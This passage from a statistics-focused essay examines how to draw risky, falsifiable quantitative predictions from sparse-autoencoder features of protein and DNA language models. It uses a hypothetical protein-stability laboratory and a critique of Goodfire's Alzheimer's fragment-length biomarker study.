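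Two mistakes are easy to make in this sum. The first is to use only the slope's standard error, which statistical software reports prominently. This gives a range of 3.6 to 4.4, which is reasonable for the average of many variants with this activation, but about 44% of single measurements would fall outside it. The second is to count the assay error twice. The points in the calibration plot already contain assay error, so the researchers should either enter their spread around the line, about 0.47 degrees, once or separate it into its two parts. With only 15 variants, they should also use a multiplier of about 2.1 instead of 1.96, which widens the range slightly, to 2.9 to 5.1.

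The scatter between variants matters most. If it were 1.5 degrees instead of 0.4, the combined error would be 1.53 degrees and the predicted range would run from 1 to 7 degrees. Ordinary changes land in that range 16% of the time, compared with 4% for a range of 3 to 5 degrees and 25% for any rise. The prediction would therefore be hardly riskier than predicting only a rise.

More calibration data would not fix this. With the larger scatter, the laboratory would need about 160 variants instead of 15 to estimate the slope to within 0.08, and even a perfectly known slope would leave the range at 1 to 7. The researchers would have to reduce the scatter, perhaps by restricting the claim to changes in one part of the enzyme or by finding a second measurement that accounts for the differences between variants with equal activation.

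### A rival with its own number

The obvious alternative explanation for a feature that appears to track heat stability is amino-acid composition, meaning how much of each amino acid a protein contains. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used autoencoder features from the protein model ESM-2 to predict melting temperatures for 48,000 proteins from 13 species, and found that the predictions relied mostly on simple amino-acid statistics. In one layer, the features with the largest positive weights responded to arginine, tyrosine and leucine, and the features with the largest negative weights responded to glutamine, aspartic acid and threonine. Biologists already knew that proteins with little glutamine tend to withstand heat.

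A sceptic could therefore say that the laboratory's pattern works only by adding arginine or removing glutamine. The researchers can calibrate this explanation on the same 15 variants, using amino-acid counts instead of activation. Suppose it predicts a rise of 0 to 2 degrees for the new variant. That range doesn't overlap with the one predicted from activation, so no result can agree with both explanations. If composition predicted 3.5 degrees, the researchers should look for a different variant before spending money on this one. Ideally, the variant would activate the feature strongly but contain the same amino acids as the original in a slightly different order, so that composition would predict no change.

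The last step is to write down what counts as failure. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that a falsifiable claim about a feature needs, among other things, "clear criteria for success or failure", and they think many current interpretations fall short. Our laboratory could write that any measured change below 3.0 or above 5.0 degrees is a failure. It could also exclude any run in which the measured melting temperature of a reference protein is more than half a degree from its known value. The researchers need to set this second condition beforehand, because they will be much more inclined to suspect the instrument after a disappointing result. They should also expect a correct prediction to fail about one time in twenty.

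### Why the first estimate is usually too large

Step 4 requires calibration data that was not used to choose the feature, to avoid the winner's curse, which *MUSE* (2025) describes as the tendency of effects chosen for being large to be overestimated. An estimate can be large because the true effect is large or because errors pushed it upwards, so choosing the largest estimates favours both large effects and upward errors.

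Suppose the laboratory starts with 20 candidate features, each with a true slope of 1.6 degrees per unit. The first dataset is small, so each estimated slope has a standard error of 0.5. The researchers pick the feature with the steepest estimated slope. The highest of 20 such estimates is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the chosen feature's estimated slope will be about 2.5. The researchers would then predict a rise of 6.3 degrees for the new variant, when the real rise is about 4.0. The prediction would probably fail even though the feature is as good as they need it to be.

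If they measure the winner again on new variants, the new errors can't have affected their choice, so the second estimate will be too high about as often as too low and will average 1.6.

The same thing happens when researchers keep every feature that passes a significance test. If the true slope is β and an estimate has to exceed a threshold *c* to pass, the estimates that pass have an average of

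$$\beta + \mathrm{SE}\cdot\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}, \qquad a = \frac{c-\beta}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the same bell-curve share as before. With a standard error of 0.5 and a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the results are as follows:

| True slope | Chance of passing | Average estimate if it passes | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 1.25 | 149% |
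| 1.0 | 52% | 1.39 | 39% |
| 1.6 | 89% | 1.70 | 6% |

Weak features rarely pass the threshold, but those that do look more than twice as strong as they are. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same general pattern in online experiments, where the upward bias grows with the noise and the threshold and shrinks as the true effect gets larger.

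If a laboratory cannot collect new measurements, it can split the ones it has, then choose the feature on one half and estimate its slope on the other. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that this removes the bias but widens the confidence interval, and that researchers may pick the wrong winner from the smaller sample. With half the data, a standard error of 0.5 becomes about 0.7. Researchers can recover some precision by swapping the halves and averaging the results, but this makes sense only if they choose the same feature both times. Otherwise they are averaging the slopes of two different features. Mudd and colleagues prefer to shrink large estimates towards more typical values. The answer then depends on what researchers assume is typical, though they designed their version of the method to reduce this dependence.

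As with labels, the two sets should not contain near-copies of the same proteins. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, used stability measurements for 412 protein domains, which are parts of proteins that fold on their own. They chose 1,404 of 40,960 features using about 70% of the domains and tested them on the rest, which shared less than 30% of their sequence with the first group. In an earlier version of the paper, *MotifAE Reveals Functional Motifs from Protein Language Model* (2025), the selected features improved on the original ESM2 model's predictions for 97.5% of the proteins used for selection and 88% of the others. Typical accuracy was the same in both groups, so selection seems to have done little harm here, perhaps because it involved so many proteins.

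### Other ways to get a number

Calibration is the most direct of several ways to get a number from a network. Each depends on a different assumption about how the network relates to the world.

| Route | What it gives | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | degrees per unit of activation | the new case belongs to the population that supplied the calibration data |
| Distilling the feature into a simple model | a readable coefficient for each property of the protein | the simple model keeps what matters, and the network weighs the properties as nature does |
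| Fitting an equation to internal activity | exponents and constants | the equation also describes the process that produced the data |
| Reading the shape of the representation | a threshold or a period, in units of the input | the shape comes from the world and not from the design of the network or autoencoder |
| Changing the input inside the model | a predicted response, in units of the model's output | the network responds to the change as a real protein would |

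To distil a feature, researchers look for a few measurable properties that predict its activation. Suppose the heat-stability feature rises by 0.5 units, with a standard error of 0.05, for each extra salt bridge (an attraction between amino acids with opposite charges). Multiplying this rise by the calibrated slope gives 0.8 degrees per salt bridge. The relative errors, 10% for the rise and 5% for the slope, combine to about 11%, so the standard error is 0.09 degrees per salt bridge. Anyone who can count salt bridges could test this prediction without access to the network.

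Simple models lose information, however. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) replaces ESM2 with a sparser network and looks for small circuits inside it. Circuits with far less than 1% of the sparse features retain up to 79% of the model's accuracy, but the missing part could be what matters for a particular enzyme. A distilled model should also do better than one built without a network. This may be difficult, because McGuinness, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *Role of simple descriptors and applicability domain*, predicted changes in melting temperature from simple physical and chemical properties around each mutation, and did as well as more complicated methods. They also tested their model blind on 96 newly designed variants, which they say most earlier publications had not done.

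Researchers usually fit an equation to internal activity with symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of operations for a short formula that matches the data. Suppose the program finds that the activation is proportional to the number of salt bridges divided by the square root of the protein's length. Activations have no units, so the constant in front has no physical meaning until someone calibrates it. The square root does not depend on the activation's scale, so the researchers can predict before calibration that the same number of salt bridges will add half as much stability to a protein four times as long. However, several formulas may fit the available proteins equally well but give different predictions for longer ones.

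The shape of a representation sometimes gives a number directly. If a network trained on weather records arranges the days in a loop that closes after 365 steps, the loop gives a period in days without calibration. But the loop might also reflect dates in the input, in which case the network has only learned the calendar. A feature can also suggest a threshold. If a protein feature stays at zero until the third salt bridge and then switches on, stability may jump at that point. But the TopK step in many autoencoders creates thresholds even where nature has none, so researchers should check that the jump also appears in the network's original activity.

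The final route uses the network in place of the laboratory. Researchers change a protein's sequence or one of the network's internal features and record how the output changes. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* reports that fixing or removing certain features while a model generated enzymes increased the enzymes' predicted activity. This route makes the most demanding assumption of the five, because a network can predict natural proteins well from a pattern that has no effect when someone copies it into a protein.

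One experiment can be partly checked against real measurements. Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, used 24 measured variants of a protein to find its most predictive features, turned those features up, and had the model write new sequences. For most proteins, another network scored the results, but one dataset contained a measurement for every combination of amino acids at four positions, so its scores are measured values. The 50 steered designs averaged 0.67, compared with 0.33 for random changes. The best steered design scored 3.89, only slightly above the best random one at 3.61. Steering clearly beat chance on average, but it did not produce a numerical prediction that a measurement could refute.

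### How accurate are published calibrations?

Most projects that relate protein features to measured stability or fitness (how well a variant does its job) predict how variants rank. They report a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. Tsui and colleagues fitted features to between 8 and 384 measured variants from each of six datasets. With 24 variants, the rank correlation averaged 0.42 when the test variants were a random sample. With 384, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.82. One of the hardest tests was to learn only from variants worse than the natural protein and then rank the better ones. Engineers trying to improve a protein often have to extrapolate this way.

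A method can rank mutations well without predicting stability in any unit. Hou and colleagues trained their feature selection to rank mutations by stability, and its output is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Doubling every output would leave the ranking unchanged, so someone would have to calibrate the output before it could predict stability in degrees. The researchers evaluated their redesigned proteins only with a physics program, and acknowledge that laboratory tests are still needed.

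Other projects are further from a physical prediction. The AMIR Lab at Georgia Tech describes a "stability" feature that appears in the model when a beneficial mutation is introduced into a protein called GB1, but does not quantify it. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports that the more positions at which a mutation weakens a feature, the more function the protein loses in laboratory data. *GOLF* fits features to scores from another model that predicts harmful mutations, so any errors in those scores carry over into the calibration.

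*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* is the closest published case to our laboratory's, and it predicts in degrees. The underlying model had a typical error of 6.7 degrees on 147 nanobodies that were not in its training data. Taken at face value, this means a 95% range of about 13 degrees either way. The error may be smaller for the difference between a nanobody and its mutant, because shared errors would cancel, but only measurements of mutants could show how much smaller.

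The researchers used the features to predict the effects of nine mutations and compared the results with a detailed simulation of the atoms. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect in eight of the nine cases, but differed greatly on its size. In the simulation, one mutation made the nanobody more stable by 37 kilojoules per mole, while the features predicted a rise in melting temperature of only 1.1 degrees. Another made it less stable by 6 kilojoules per mole, while the features predicted a drop of 17.6 degrees. For a protein that melts at 60 °C and absorbs 400 kilojoules per mole when it unfolds, the simulated changes would correspond to roughly 31 degrees up and 5 degrees down. Both sets of numbers are calculations, so comparing them doesn't show which is wrong. Laboratory measurements of the nine mutants could have tested the predictions in degrees.

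Predicting how a mutation changes a protein's melting temperature is hard with any method. *Reviewing Challenges of Predicting Protein Melting Temperature Change Upon Mutation* (Louis and Abriata, 2021) concludes that existing programs capture overall trends but are not very reliable in practice.

The published correlations also suggest that the scatter of 0.4 degrees in our example is optimistic. If changes in melting temperature have a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and a feature score correlates with them at *r*, the scatter that remains is

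$$3\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

Hou and colleagues reached a median rank correlation of 0.61 on proteins they had not used for selection. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation, the remaining scatter is 2.4 degrees, and the laboratory's prediction for its new variant would run from −0.7 to 8.7 degrees. About a third of ordinary changes would fall in that range, but only a quarter satisfy "it rises", so the range would be the less risky prediction. The correlation would have to be 0.99 to reduce the scatter to 0.4 degrees.

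## What can be predicted when a feature supports no exact number?

With the scatter that published correlations imply, the protein laboratory's prediction ran from −0.7 to 8.7 degrees, which is less risky than predicting a rise of any size. The researchers could publish a narrower range, but they would be inventing the precision. Meehl recognised this problem in the same 1967 paper in which he criticised directional predictions. He wrote that it was "nobody's fault" if psychological theories were too undeveloped to yield exact values, and that psychologists could hardly avoid the problem without building numerical theories prematurely.

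In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman accepts Meehl's diagnosis but doesn't want psychologists to imitate physics. He writes that strong models of human behaviour are gross oversimplifications that nobody expects to fit. He would rather have researchers build the best model they can, find where it fails, and replace it. This approach would suit a laboratory whose calibration is still rough. But researchers who revise a model after every result can keep it from ever failing, so each version should rule out some results before the next measurement.

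Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* that many psychologists are not ready to test hypotheses. Researchers first need to define their concepts, check that their measures capture those concepts, work out what causes what, and find out when those causal relationships stop holding. If a journal makes them state an expected effect size before they know this, they tend to enter a conventional "medium" one. Scheel and colleagues warn that this could end up "replacing one mindless ritual with another". The protein laboratory would make much the same mistake if it borrowed "3 to 5 degrees" from a paper about a different enzyme.

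They recommend working on the weakest step between the theory and the test. For the protein feature, this might be the label, or the assumption that the pattern works in an enzyme it has been copied into as it does in nature. But even a rough hypothesis can rule out many results without predicting an exact number.

### Orders, shapes and curves

In 1978 Meehl listed what a theory might predict when it can't predict a value: ranges, orderings, second-order differences, peaks and valleys, and the general form of a curve. Suppose the laboratory makes five versions of its enzyme, each with the feature more active than in the last, and predicts only that the melting temperatures will rise in the same order. Five values can fall in 120 orders, all equally likely if the feature has nothing to do with heat.

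| Prediction for the five versions | Orders that fit | Chance by luck |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest activation gives a higher melting temperature than the weakest | 60 | 1 in 2 |
| The middle version has the highest melting temperature | 24 | 1 in 5 |
| Melting temperature rises up to the middle version and then falls | 6 | 1 in 20 |
| The order is as predicted, but one neighbouring pair may be reversed | 5 | 1 in 24 |
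| The order is exactly as predicted | 1 | 1 in 120 |

*When the Numbers Do Not Add Up* (2021) argues that verbal theories can predict an order at best, and that such predictions are not high-risk tests. This is true for two groups, where predicting the order only means predicting which is higher, but a prediction of the complete order of five groups is riskier than most predictions of a range.

However, a true hypothesis will often fail this test. Suppose each step in activation adds 1.6 degrees, and single variants scatter around their expected values by 2.4 degrees. The five melting temperatures will come out in the right order only about 12% of the time. That is still about 15 times as often as by luck, so a success would be impressive even though a failure would mean very little. If the laboratory made 25 variants at each level and compared the averages, a true hypothesis would pass about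 96% of the time.

A second-order difference is a difference between differences. Suppose the researchers think the pattern works because two of its amino acids have opposite charges and form a salt bridge. They could make one version of the enzyme with both amino acids, two versions with one each, and one with neither, and predict that

$$(T_{both} - T_{first}) - (T_{second} - T_{neither}) > 0$$

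Adding the second amino acid should help more when the first is already there. This predicts only a direction. Biochemists call the design a double-mutant cycle. It subtracts the second amino acid's effect without the first from its effect with the first, which removes whatever each does alone. If the pattern works only by changing the enzyme's composition, the effects of the two amino acids should add up, and the difference should be near zero. The error is larger than in a two-measurement comparison because the calculation uses four measurements.

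A theory can also predict a pattern of peaks in a graph. Meehl's example was a theory that predicts three peaks, each higher than the last, where the first two are closer together than the second and third. Even if we take the three peaks for granted, the heights would be in the right order by luck 1 time in 6, and the first gap would be the shorter one 1 time in 2, so both predictions would be right by luck about 1 time in 12.

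To find a peak or a curve, researchers have to test more than two conditions. Scheel and colleagues recommend varying a quantity across its whole range, as medical researchers do when they measure responses to many doses of a nutrient. Going beyond the natural range can also help. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen made unnaturally large eggs and found that female birds preferred them to normal ones. The protein laboratory could design variants that activate its feature more strongly than any natural protein does, and see whether the melting temperature keeps rising or levels off.

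A theory can constrain a curve without giving its formula. Meehl's example was Wien's law, which physicists used in the early days of quantum theory. It concerns the radiation inside a hot cavity, and relates its energy *E* at each wavelength λ to the temperature *T*:

$$E\,\lambda^5 = f(\lambda T)$$

The physicists did not know the function *f*. But if the law was right, measurements at every temperature had to fall on the same curve when plotted as $E\lambda^5$ against λ*T*, and the graph showed that they did.

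The protein laboratory could try the same thing with the formula in which activation depends on the number of salt bridges divided by the square root of the protein's length. If stability depends on the same ratio, short and long proteins should fall on one curve when the gain in melting temperature is plotted against that ratio. The prediction fails if each length has its own curve. The researchers can test this without knowing how many degrees a salt bridge adds.

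Meehl's strongest recommendation was to estimate the same unknown quantity in two or more independent ways and check that the answers agree. Chemists trust their value for the number of molecules in a mole because about a dozen different methods give nearly the same figure. He had developed a method of this kind for estimating what share of a population belongs to a hidden category, such as people with a particular genetic risk, from several imperfect indicators. If the share is *P* and the two groups' averages differ by Δ*y* on one indicator and Δ*z* on another, then the covariance of the indicators across the whole population should be close to

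$$P(1-P)\,\Delta y\,\Delta z$$

He and a colleague tried this check and three others on 600 simulated samples. The method had given at least one inaccurate estimate in 228 of them, and the checks flagged all 228. They also wrongly flagged 36 of the 372 accurate samples. The simulated data followed bell curves, so real data might be harder to check. A laboratory that doesn't know its feature's slope in advance could still predict that two unrelated enzymes will give the same slope, within a stated margin.

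### Several directions at once

Another approach is to make many weak predictions. *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research* (Lykken, 1968) begins with a study of psychiatric patients who saw frogs in inkblots. The study tested a theory that some patients unconsciously believe babies are conceived through the mouth, and that these patients tend both to see frogs and to have eating disorders. Of 31 patients who saw frogs, 19 had eating disorders, compared with 5 of 31 who didn't see frogs. Lykken asked 20 colleagues how probable they thought the theory was, before and after he told them the result. The median answer was 1% both times.

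Lykken also estimated how large the effect should have been. He generously assumed that half of the patients who saw frogs held the belief, that half of these believers had eating disorders, and that the nonbelievers had them at the usual rate of 16%. The expected rate of eating disorders among all the patients who saw frogs was then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 33%. The observed rate was 61%, so the strong result was a problem for the theory. A rough estimate like this can rule out effects that are too large, even when its assumptions are inexact.

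His general solution was to derive several separate predictions from a theory and test them all. If each has an even chance of success, *n* independent predictions all succeed by luck with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

which is 1 in 256 for eight predictions. Leventhal (1994), in *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox*, reviewed the proposed answers to Meehl and rejected all except this one, which Kukla had also defended in 1990.

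Predictions about direction alone can rule out most possible results. Scheel and colleagues give the example of Charles Dufay, who experimented with electricity in the 18th century, before there was a good theory of it. He came to think that there were two kinds of electricity, and that objects with the same kind repel each other while objects with different kinds attract. Five electrified objects make ten pairs, so there are 1,024 possible patterns of attraction and repulsion, but only 16 are possible under Dufay's hypothesis. A random pattern would therefore fit the hypothesis 1 time in 64, even though it doesn't predict the strength of any force.

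Lykken noted that predictions from one theory are seldom strictly independent, which can make it much more likely that they all succeed by chance. Suppose the protein laboratory alters its enzyme in eight ways and compares every version with a single measurement of the original. If the changes do nothing, the nine readings differ only by measurement error, but all eight versions will still appear more stable whenever the original gives the lowest reading, which happens 1 time in 9. Measuring eight kinds of heat stability in the same proteins may be worse. If the changes do nothing and the eight results correlate with each other at 0.8, they will all have the predicted sign about 1 time in 4.

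The laboratory can predict in advance which four versions will be more stable than the original and which four will be less stable. One unlucky reading of the original then can't make all eight predictions come true, and the chance of success by luck falls from 1 in 9 to 1 in 630. A common cause that pushes every version in the same direction, such as descent from heat-loving microbes, would also fail to produce the predicted pattern.

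Meehl objected to counting successes and failures equally, and doubted that such tallies were very useful. He imagined a theory that had passed seven significance tests and failed three, and called it "preposterous" to conclude that the theory was well supported. Serlin and Lapsley replied that successful theories in physics had also survived many contrary results, and that researchers can reasonably keep a theory until they have a better one.

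Suppose that a true theory gets the direction right only 80% of the time, because of measurement error, and a worthless one gets it right half the time. A score of exactly seven out of ten is then only 1.7 times as likely for the true theory as for the worthless one, while ten out of ten is about 110 times as likely. Meehl was therefore right that seven out of ten is poor support, but the three failures don't refute the theory either.

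In practice nobody knows these percentages for a published literature. Meehl (1990) listed ten factors that make such tallies nearly impossible to interpret. Some, such as studies that are too small, make good theories look worse, and others, such as the crud factor and failures going unpublished, make bad ones look better. A laboratory that announces all its predictions in advance and reports every result avoids some of these problems, though not the crud factor.

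### The smallest effect that would matter

Serlin and Lapsley's good-enough principle offers a more direct remedy for weak directional predictions. Researchers who predict a direction must also say how large the effect has to be, and an effect smaller than this counts as a failure. If the minimum is Δ, they test whether

$$\frac{x - \Delta}{\mathrm{SE}} > 1.645$$

where *x* is the observed effect. Suppose the laboratory requires a rise of more than 2 degrees and its standard error is 0.25. A measured rise of 2.3 degrees is nine standard errors above zero but only 1.2 above the minimum, so it isn't enough. The researchers would need to measure at least 2.4. This is the same calculation as Mayo's severity for the claim "more than 2 degrees", except that the researchers have to choose the 2 beforehand.

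Predicting a minimum size for a correlation, rather than only its direction, solves much of Meehl's problem with large samples. With unlimited data and background correlations that have a standard deviation of 0.1, a worthless theory has a 50% chance of predicting the direction correctly. Its chance of success falls to 16% if it must predict a correlation above 0.1, and to about 2% for one above 0.2.

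The protein laboratory also does better to predict a minimum than the wide range it started with. The next table assumes an expected rise of 4 degrees with a scatter of 2.4. Ordinary changes still lower the melting temperature by 2 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 3. For simplicity, a prediction passes if the measured value fits it.

| Predicted rise | Ordinary change passes | True hypothesis passes | Success favours the hypothesis by | Failure counts against it by |
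|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 to 8.7 | 33% | 95% | 3 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| More than 0 | 25% | 95% | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| More than 2 | 9% | 80% | 9 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| More than 3 | 5% | 66% | 14 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Raising the minimum makes a success more informative but a failure less informative. An ordinary change is almost as unlikely to raise the melting temperature by more than 3 degrees as by 3 to 5 degrees, because few ordinary changes raise it by more than 5. But a prediction of "more than 3" would fail a third of the time even if the hypothesis were true.

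The weak point is the choice of Δ. Serlin and Lapsley suggest basing it on the error of the best available technique, but then Δ would shrink as instruments improve, until it hardly excluded anything. It is better to base Δ on how the result would be used. If protein engineers can already gain 1 degree with a standard method, a new method has to gain more than that to be worth using. Where no such use exists, Δ may be as arbitrary as the effect sizes that Scheel and colleagues complain about.

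### Where nothing should happen

A hypothesis about why something happens often implies that it should stop happening under certain conditions. If the pattern stabilises the enzyme through a salt bridge, the stabilising effect should disappear in a solution acidic enough to neutralise the bridge's negatively charged amino acid. If the effect comes from something else, such as tighter packing, it may well remain.

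Researchers can't support a prediction like this by failing to find a significant difference, since a bad enough instrument never finds one. They also can't expect a difference of exactly zero. In an equivalence test, they choose a margin Δ and try to show that the true effect lies inside it. The usual criterion is

$$|x| + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < \Delta$$

With a margin of 1 degree and a standard error of 0.25, the measured difference has to be smaller than about 0.6 degrees in either direction to pass. Only about one in eight ordinary changes would pass, so this prediction of no effect is riskier than "it rises". If the standard error were 1 degree, the researchers would know before starting that no result could support their claim.

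The same logic works for a predicted value other than zero. Serlin and Lapsley give an example in which a theory predicts an average of 10, and 32 measurements average 9.8 with a variance of 1.2. Their test shows that the true average is within half a standard deviation of 10. If the theory were exactly right, the same test with 32 measurements would show that the average is this close about 75% of the time.

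Scheel and colleagues want researchers to use positive and negative controls to test the assumptions behind an experiment. In the acid experiment, a positive control would be another change known to make the enzyme more stable in acid. If that change also fails to help, the acid has probably disrupted the enzyme or the measurement in some general way, and the pattern's failure to help is only weak evidence about salt bridges.

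Looking for an effect where it shouldn't occur can also show that a hypothesis is too narrow. Scheel and colleagues describe a research group that studies *kama muta*, the feeling of being moved or touched. The group's working theory was that people have this feeling when a close relationship suddenly becomes closer. But cute animals and music heard alone also produced a mild version of it. The group revised its theory to say that suddenly becoming aware of such a relationship is enough. The new theory is consistent with the music, but it rules out fewer observations, and at the time of the paper the group had not found a reliable way to produce this awareness in an experiment.

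### When a direction is enough

A prediction that gives only a direction can be a hard test if everyone expects the opposite. *The power of directional predictions in psychology* (2023) argues that the strength of such a test depends partly on how obvious the prediction is. A commenter on Gelman's post similarly said that a direction is worth predicting if the opposite one was a real possibility.

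Suppose the protein laboratory works on the tightly packed core of the enzyme, where changes lower the melting temperature by 5 degrees on average instead of 2, and only about 5% raise it. Predicting that a change will raise the melting temperature is then about as risky as predicting "3 to 5" degrees was elsewhere in the enzyme, and it requires no calibration.

Background knowledge about particular amino acids can have the same effect. Glutamine is scarce in heat-resistant proteins, so few biologists would guess that adding it would make an enzyme more stable. If a feature led researchers to predict that it would, and they were right, it would be hard to attribute their success to common sense.

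However, the knowledge that makes a direction surprising may also make the hypothesis less likely to be true. Suppose a successful prediction is 20 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If one in ten such hypotheses is true, about 69% of those that succeed will be true. If the prediction contradicts so much established biochemistry that only one in a hundred is true, about 17% of those that succeed will be true. The laboratory would then need to repeat the experiment in an unrelated enzyme. If the melting temperature rose there too, and the two results were independent, the probability that the hypothesis is true would rise to about 80%.

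## How risky were the predictions drawn from biology models?

The protein laboratory is invented, but several real groups have compared claims from biology models with new data or new experiments. Most of these claims are about which factors matter or the direction of an effect, not its size. A successful prediction is therefore more impressive when the same result would have been unlikely if the claim were false.

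### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

When cells die, some of their DNA ends up in the blood in short pieces. DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, which protect it from the enzymes that cut it up, so pieces of certain lengths are common. About 147 base pairs (the paired letters of DNA) fit around the core of one nucleosome, or about 167 including the stretch that links it to the next. Cells also attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA, in patterns that differ between cell types and change in some diseases.

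Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, trained a network called Pleiades on sequences of DNA letters and methyl tags. It then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to recognise Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. The samples came from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes what the company found when it examined the model's internal workings.

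Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's last layer and estimated how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work linked it to Alzheimer's. Others had used fragment lengths to detect cancer, but had not systematically applied them to Alzheimer's.

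From this they inferred that fragment lengths differ between people with and without the disease. The readout didn't show whether patients' fragments are longer or shorter, where in the genome to look, or how large the difference is. To find out, they returned to the same 81 people. They calculated seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, at 354 places in the genome, for a total of 2,478 candidate measures. They then drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people, selected the most useful measures in each, and kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90. They combined these 11 into one score using a simple formula, a logistic regression.

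Resampling removes measures that depend on a few unusual people, but it does little to remove those that differ by chance. If none of the 2,478 measures were related to Alzheimer's, about 124 would still differ between patients and controls at the 5% level, and the most extreme of these would differ in most resamples too. The real test was on a second group of 25 people, from the OPTIMA cohort, who had played no part in the selection.

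Goodfire reports the results as AUROCs, another name for the AUC that Movva and colleagues used for headlines. Here it is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen control. Guessing again scores 0.50.

| Measures in the classifier | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
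| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| All three, tested on Parkinson's disease | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.62 |

If about half of the 25 were patients, a useless classifier would reach an AUROC of 0.78 or more roughly 1 time in 110. Goodfire tried three kinds of measure separately, and the best of three useless classifiers would score that high about 3% of the time. Sampling luck therefore probably doesn't explain the result. The evidence about how well the classifier works is much weaker. By Mayo's measure, the claim that the true AUROC is above 0.6 has a severity of about 0.94, but the claim that it is above 0.7 has a severity of only about 0.77.

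Twenty-five people are too few to settle whether fragment length generalises better than the measures other researchers had proposed, as Goodfire also concludes. The comparison was fair, because Goodfire used the same selection procedure for all three kinds of measure. But the gap between 0.78 and 0.55 is only about 1.4 standard errors if the errors in the two scores are independent. Combining the measures raises the score from 0.78 to 0.84, which is an even smaller difference.

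Neither calculation deals with confounding. Fragment length might differ because of the disease or, as Goodfire acknowledges, because of something that accompanies a diagnosis, such as medication or the way a clinic handles patients' blood. The second cohort helps somewhat because it differed from the first in age, method of diagnosis, and possibly sample collection and sequencing. A quirk of the first cohort would probably not have carried over to the second, but the effect of a confounder present in both would have.

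The Parkinson's result is hard to interpret for the same reason. We would expect a score of 0.51 if the classifier detects something specific to Alzheimer's, but also if it depends on a quirk of the Alzheimer's cohorts or stops working on samples from a new source. Blood samples from Alzheimer's patients, processed in the same way as the Parkinson's samples, would have served as a positive control. If the classifier had recognised them and still scored 0.51 on Parkinson's, the case for specificity would be much stronger.

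### A peak, a dip and a riskier prediction

Goodfire also examined how the network arranges fragments by length. When projected into three dimensions, the activations form a smooth U-shaped curve from the shortest fragments to the longest, and the researchers measured how sharply it bends at each point. They report a minimum in the bending around 167 base pairs in their results, but peaks at 147 and 167 in their discussion. In both places, they treat 167 as a length of special importance to the network because it matches a nucleosome with its linker.

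One of the two descriptions is presumably a slip, but the interpretation fits either one, so the curve is a poor test of it. Suppose the curve has two peaks and two dips at random places between 100 and 200 base pairs, and anything within 5 base pairs counts as a match. A prediction of a peak at 167 would then be right by luck about 19% of the time. If a peak or a dip at either 147 or 167 counts, the chance rises to about 59%. Even a real peak at 167 would be weak evidence about Alzheimer's, because fragments of about that length are the most common in blood, and a network trained on such DNA would probably treat them differently from other fragments whether or not they came from people with the disease.

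Goodfire could make a riskier prediction about a third cohort by fixing the 11 measures and their weights, then predicting an AUROC above 0.70 for 200 patients and 200 controls whose blood another laboratory had collected. The estimate from 25 people is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, so it does not justify predicting a narrow range such as 0.75 to 0.81.

To see how much the minimum adds, suppose that the true AUROCs of classifiers built on irrelevant measures are spread around 0.50 in this cohort, with a standard deviation of 0.1, because age, medication and storage affect almost everything in blood. Suppose also that the true AUROC for fragment length is 0.78, give or take a standard error of 0.1.

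| Prediction for 400 new people | Irrelevant measures pass | Fragment length passes | Success favours the claim by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better than chance | 32% | 99% | 3 to 1 |
| AUROC above 0.70 | 3% | 78% | 29 to 1 |

A prediction about the fragments themselves would be even better. For instance, Goodfire might predict that, at a named place in the genome, the share of fragments shorter than 147 base pairs is higher in patients by a specific number of percentage points. Any laboratory that can sequence DNA from blood could check that number without access to Pleiades. The published classifier cannot provide it, because the researchers converted each measure into a rank within each person to reduce differences between batches of samples, and ranks have no units. They would have to calibrate the raw lengths first.

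In January Goodfire wrote that validation in larger cohorts was under way. Its page for prospective customers, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, also describes the biomarkers as undergoing experimental validation, with a publication to follow. The research report presents the work more modestly, as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first. The work did well by that standard, because using the model led the researchers to consider a kind of measurement they would otherwise have ranked below methylation, and the first small test favoured it.

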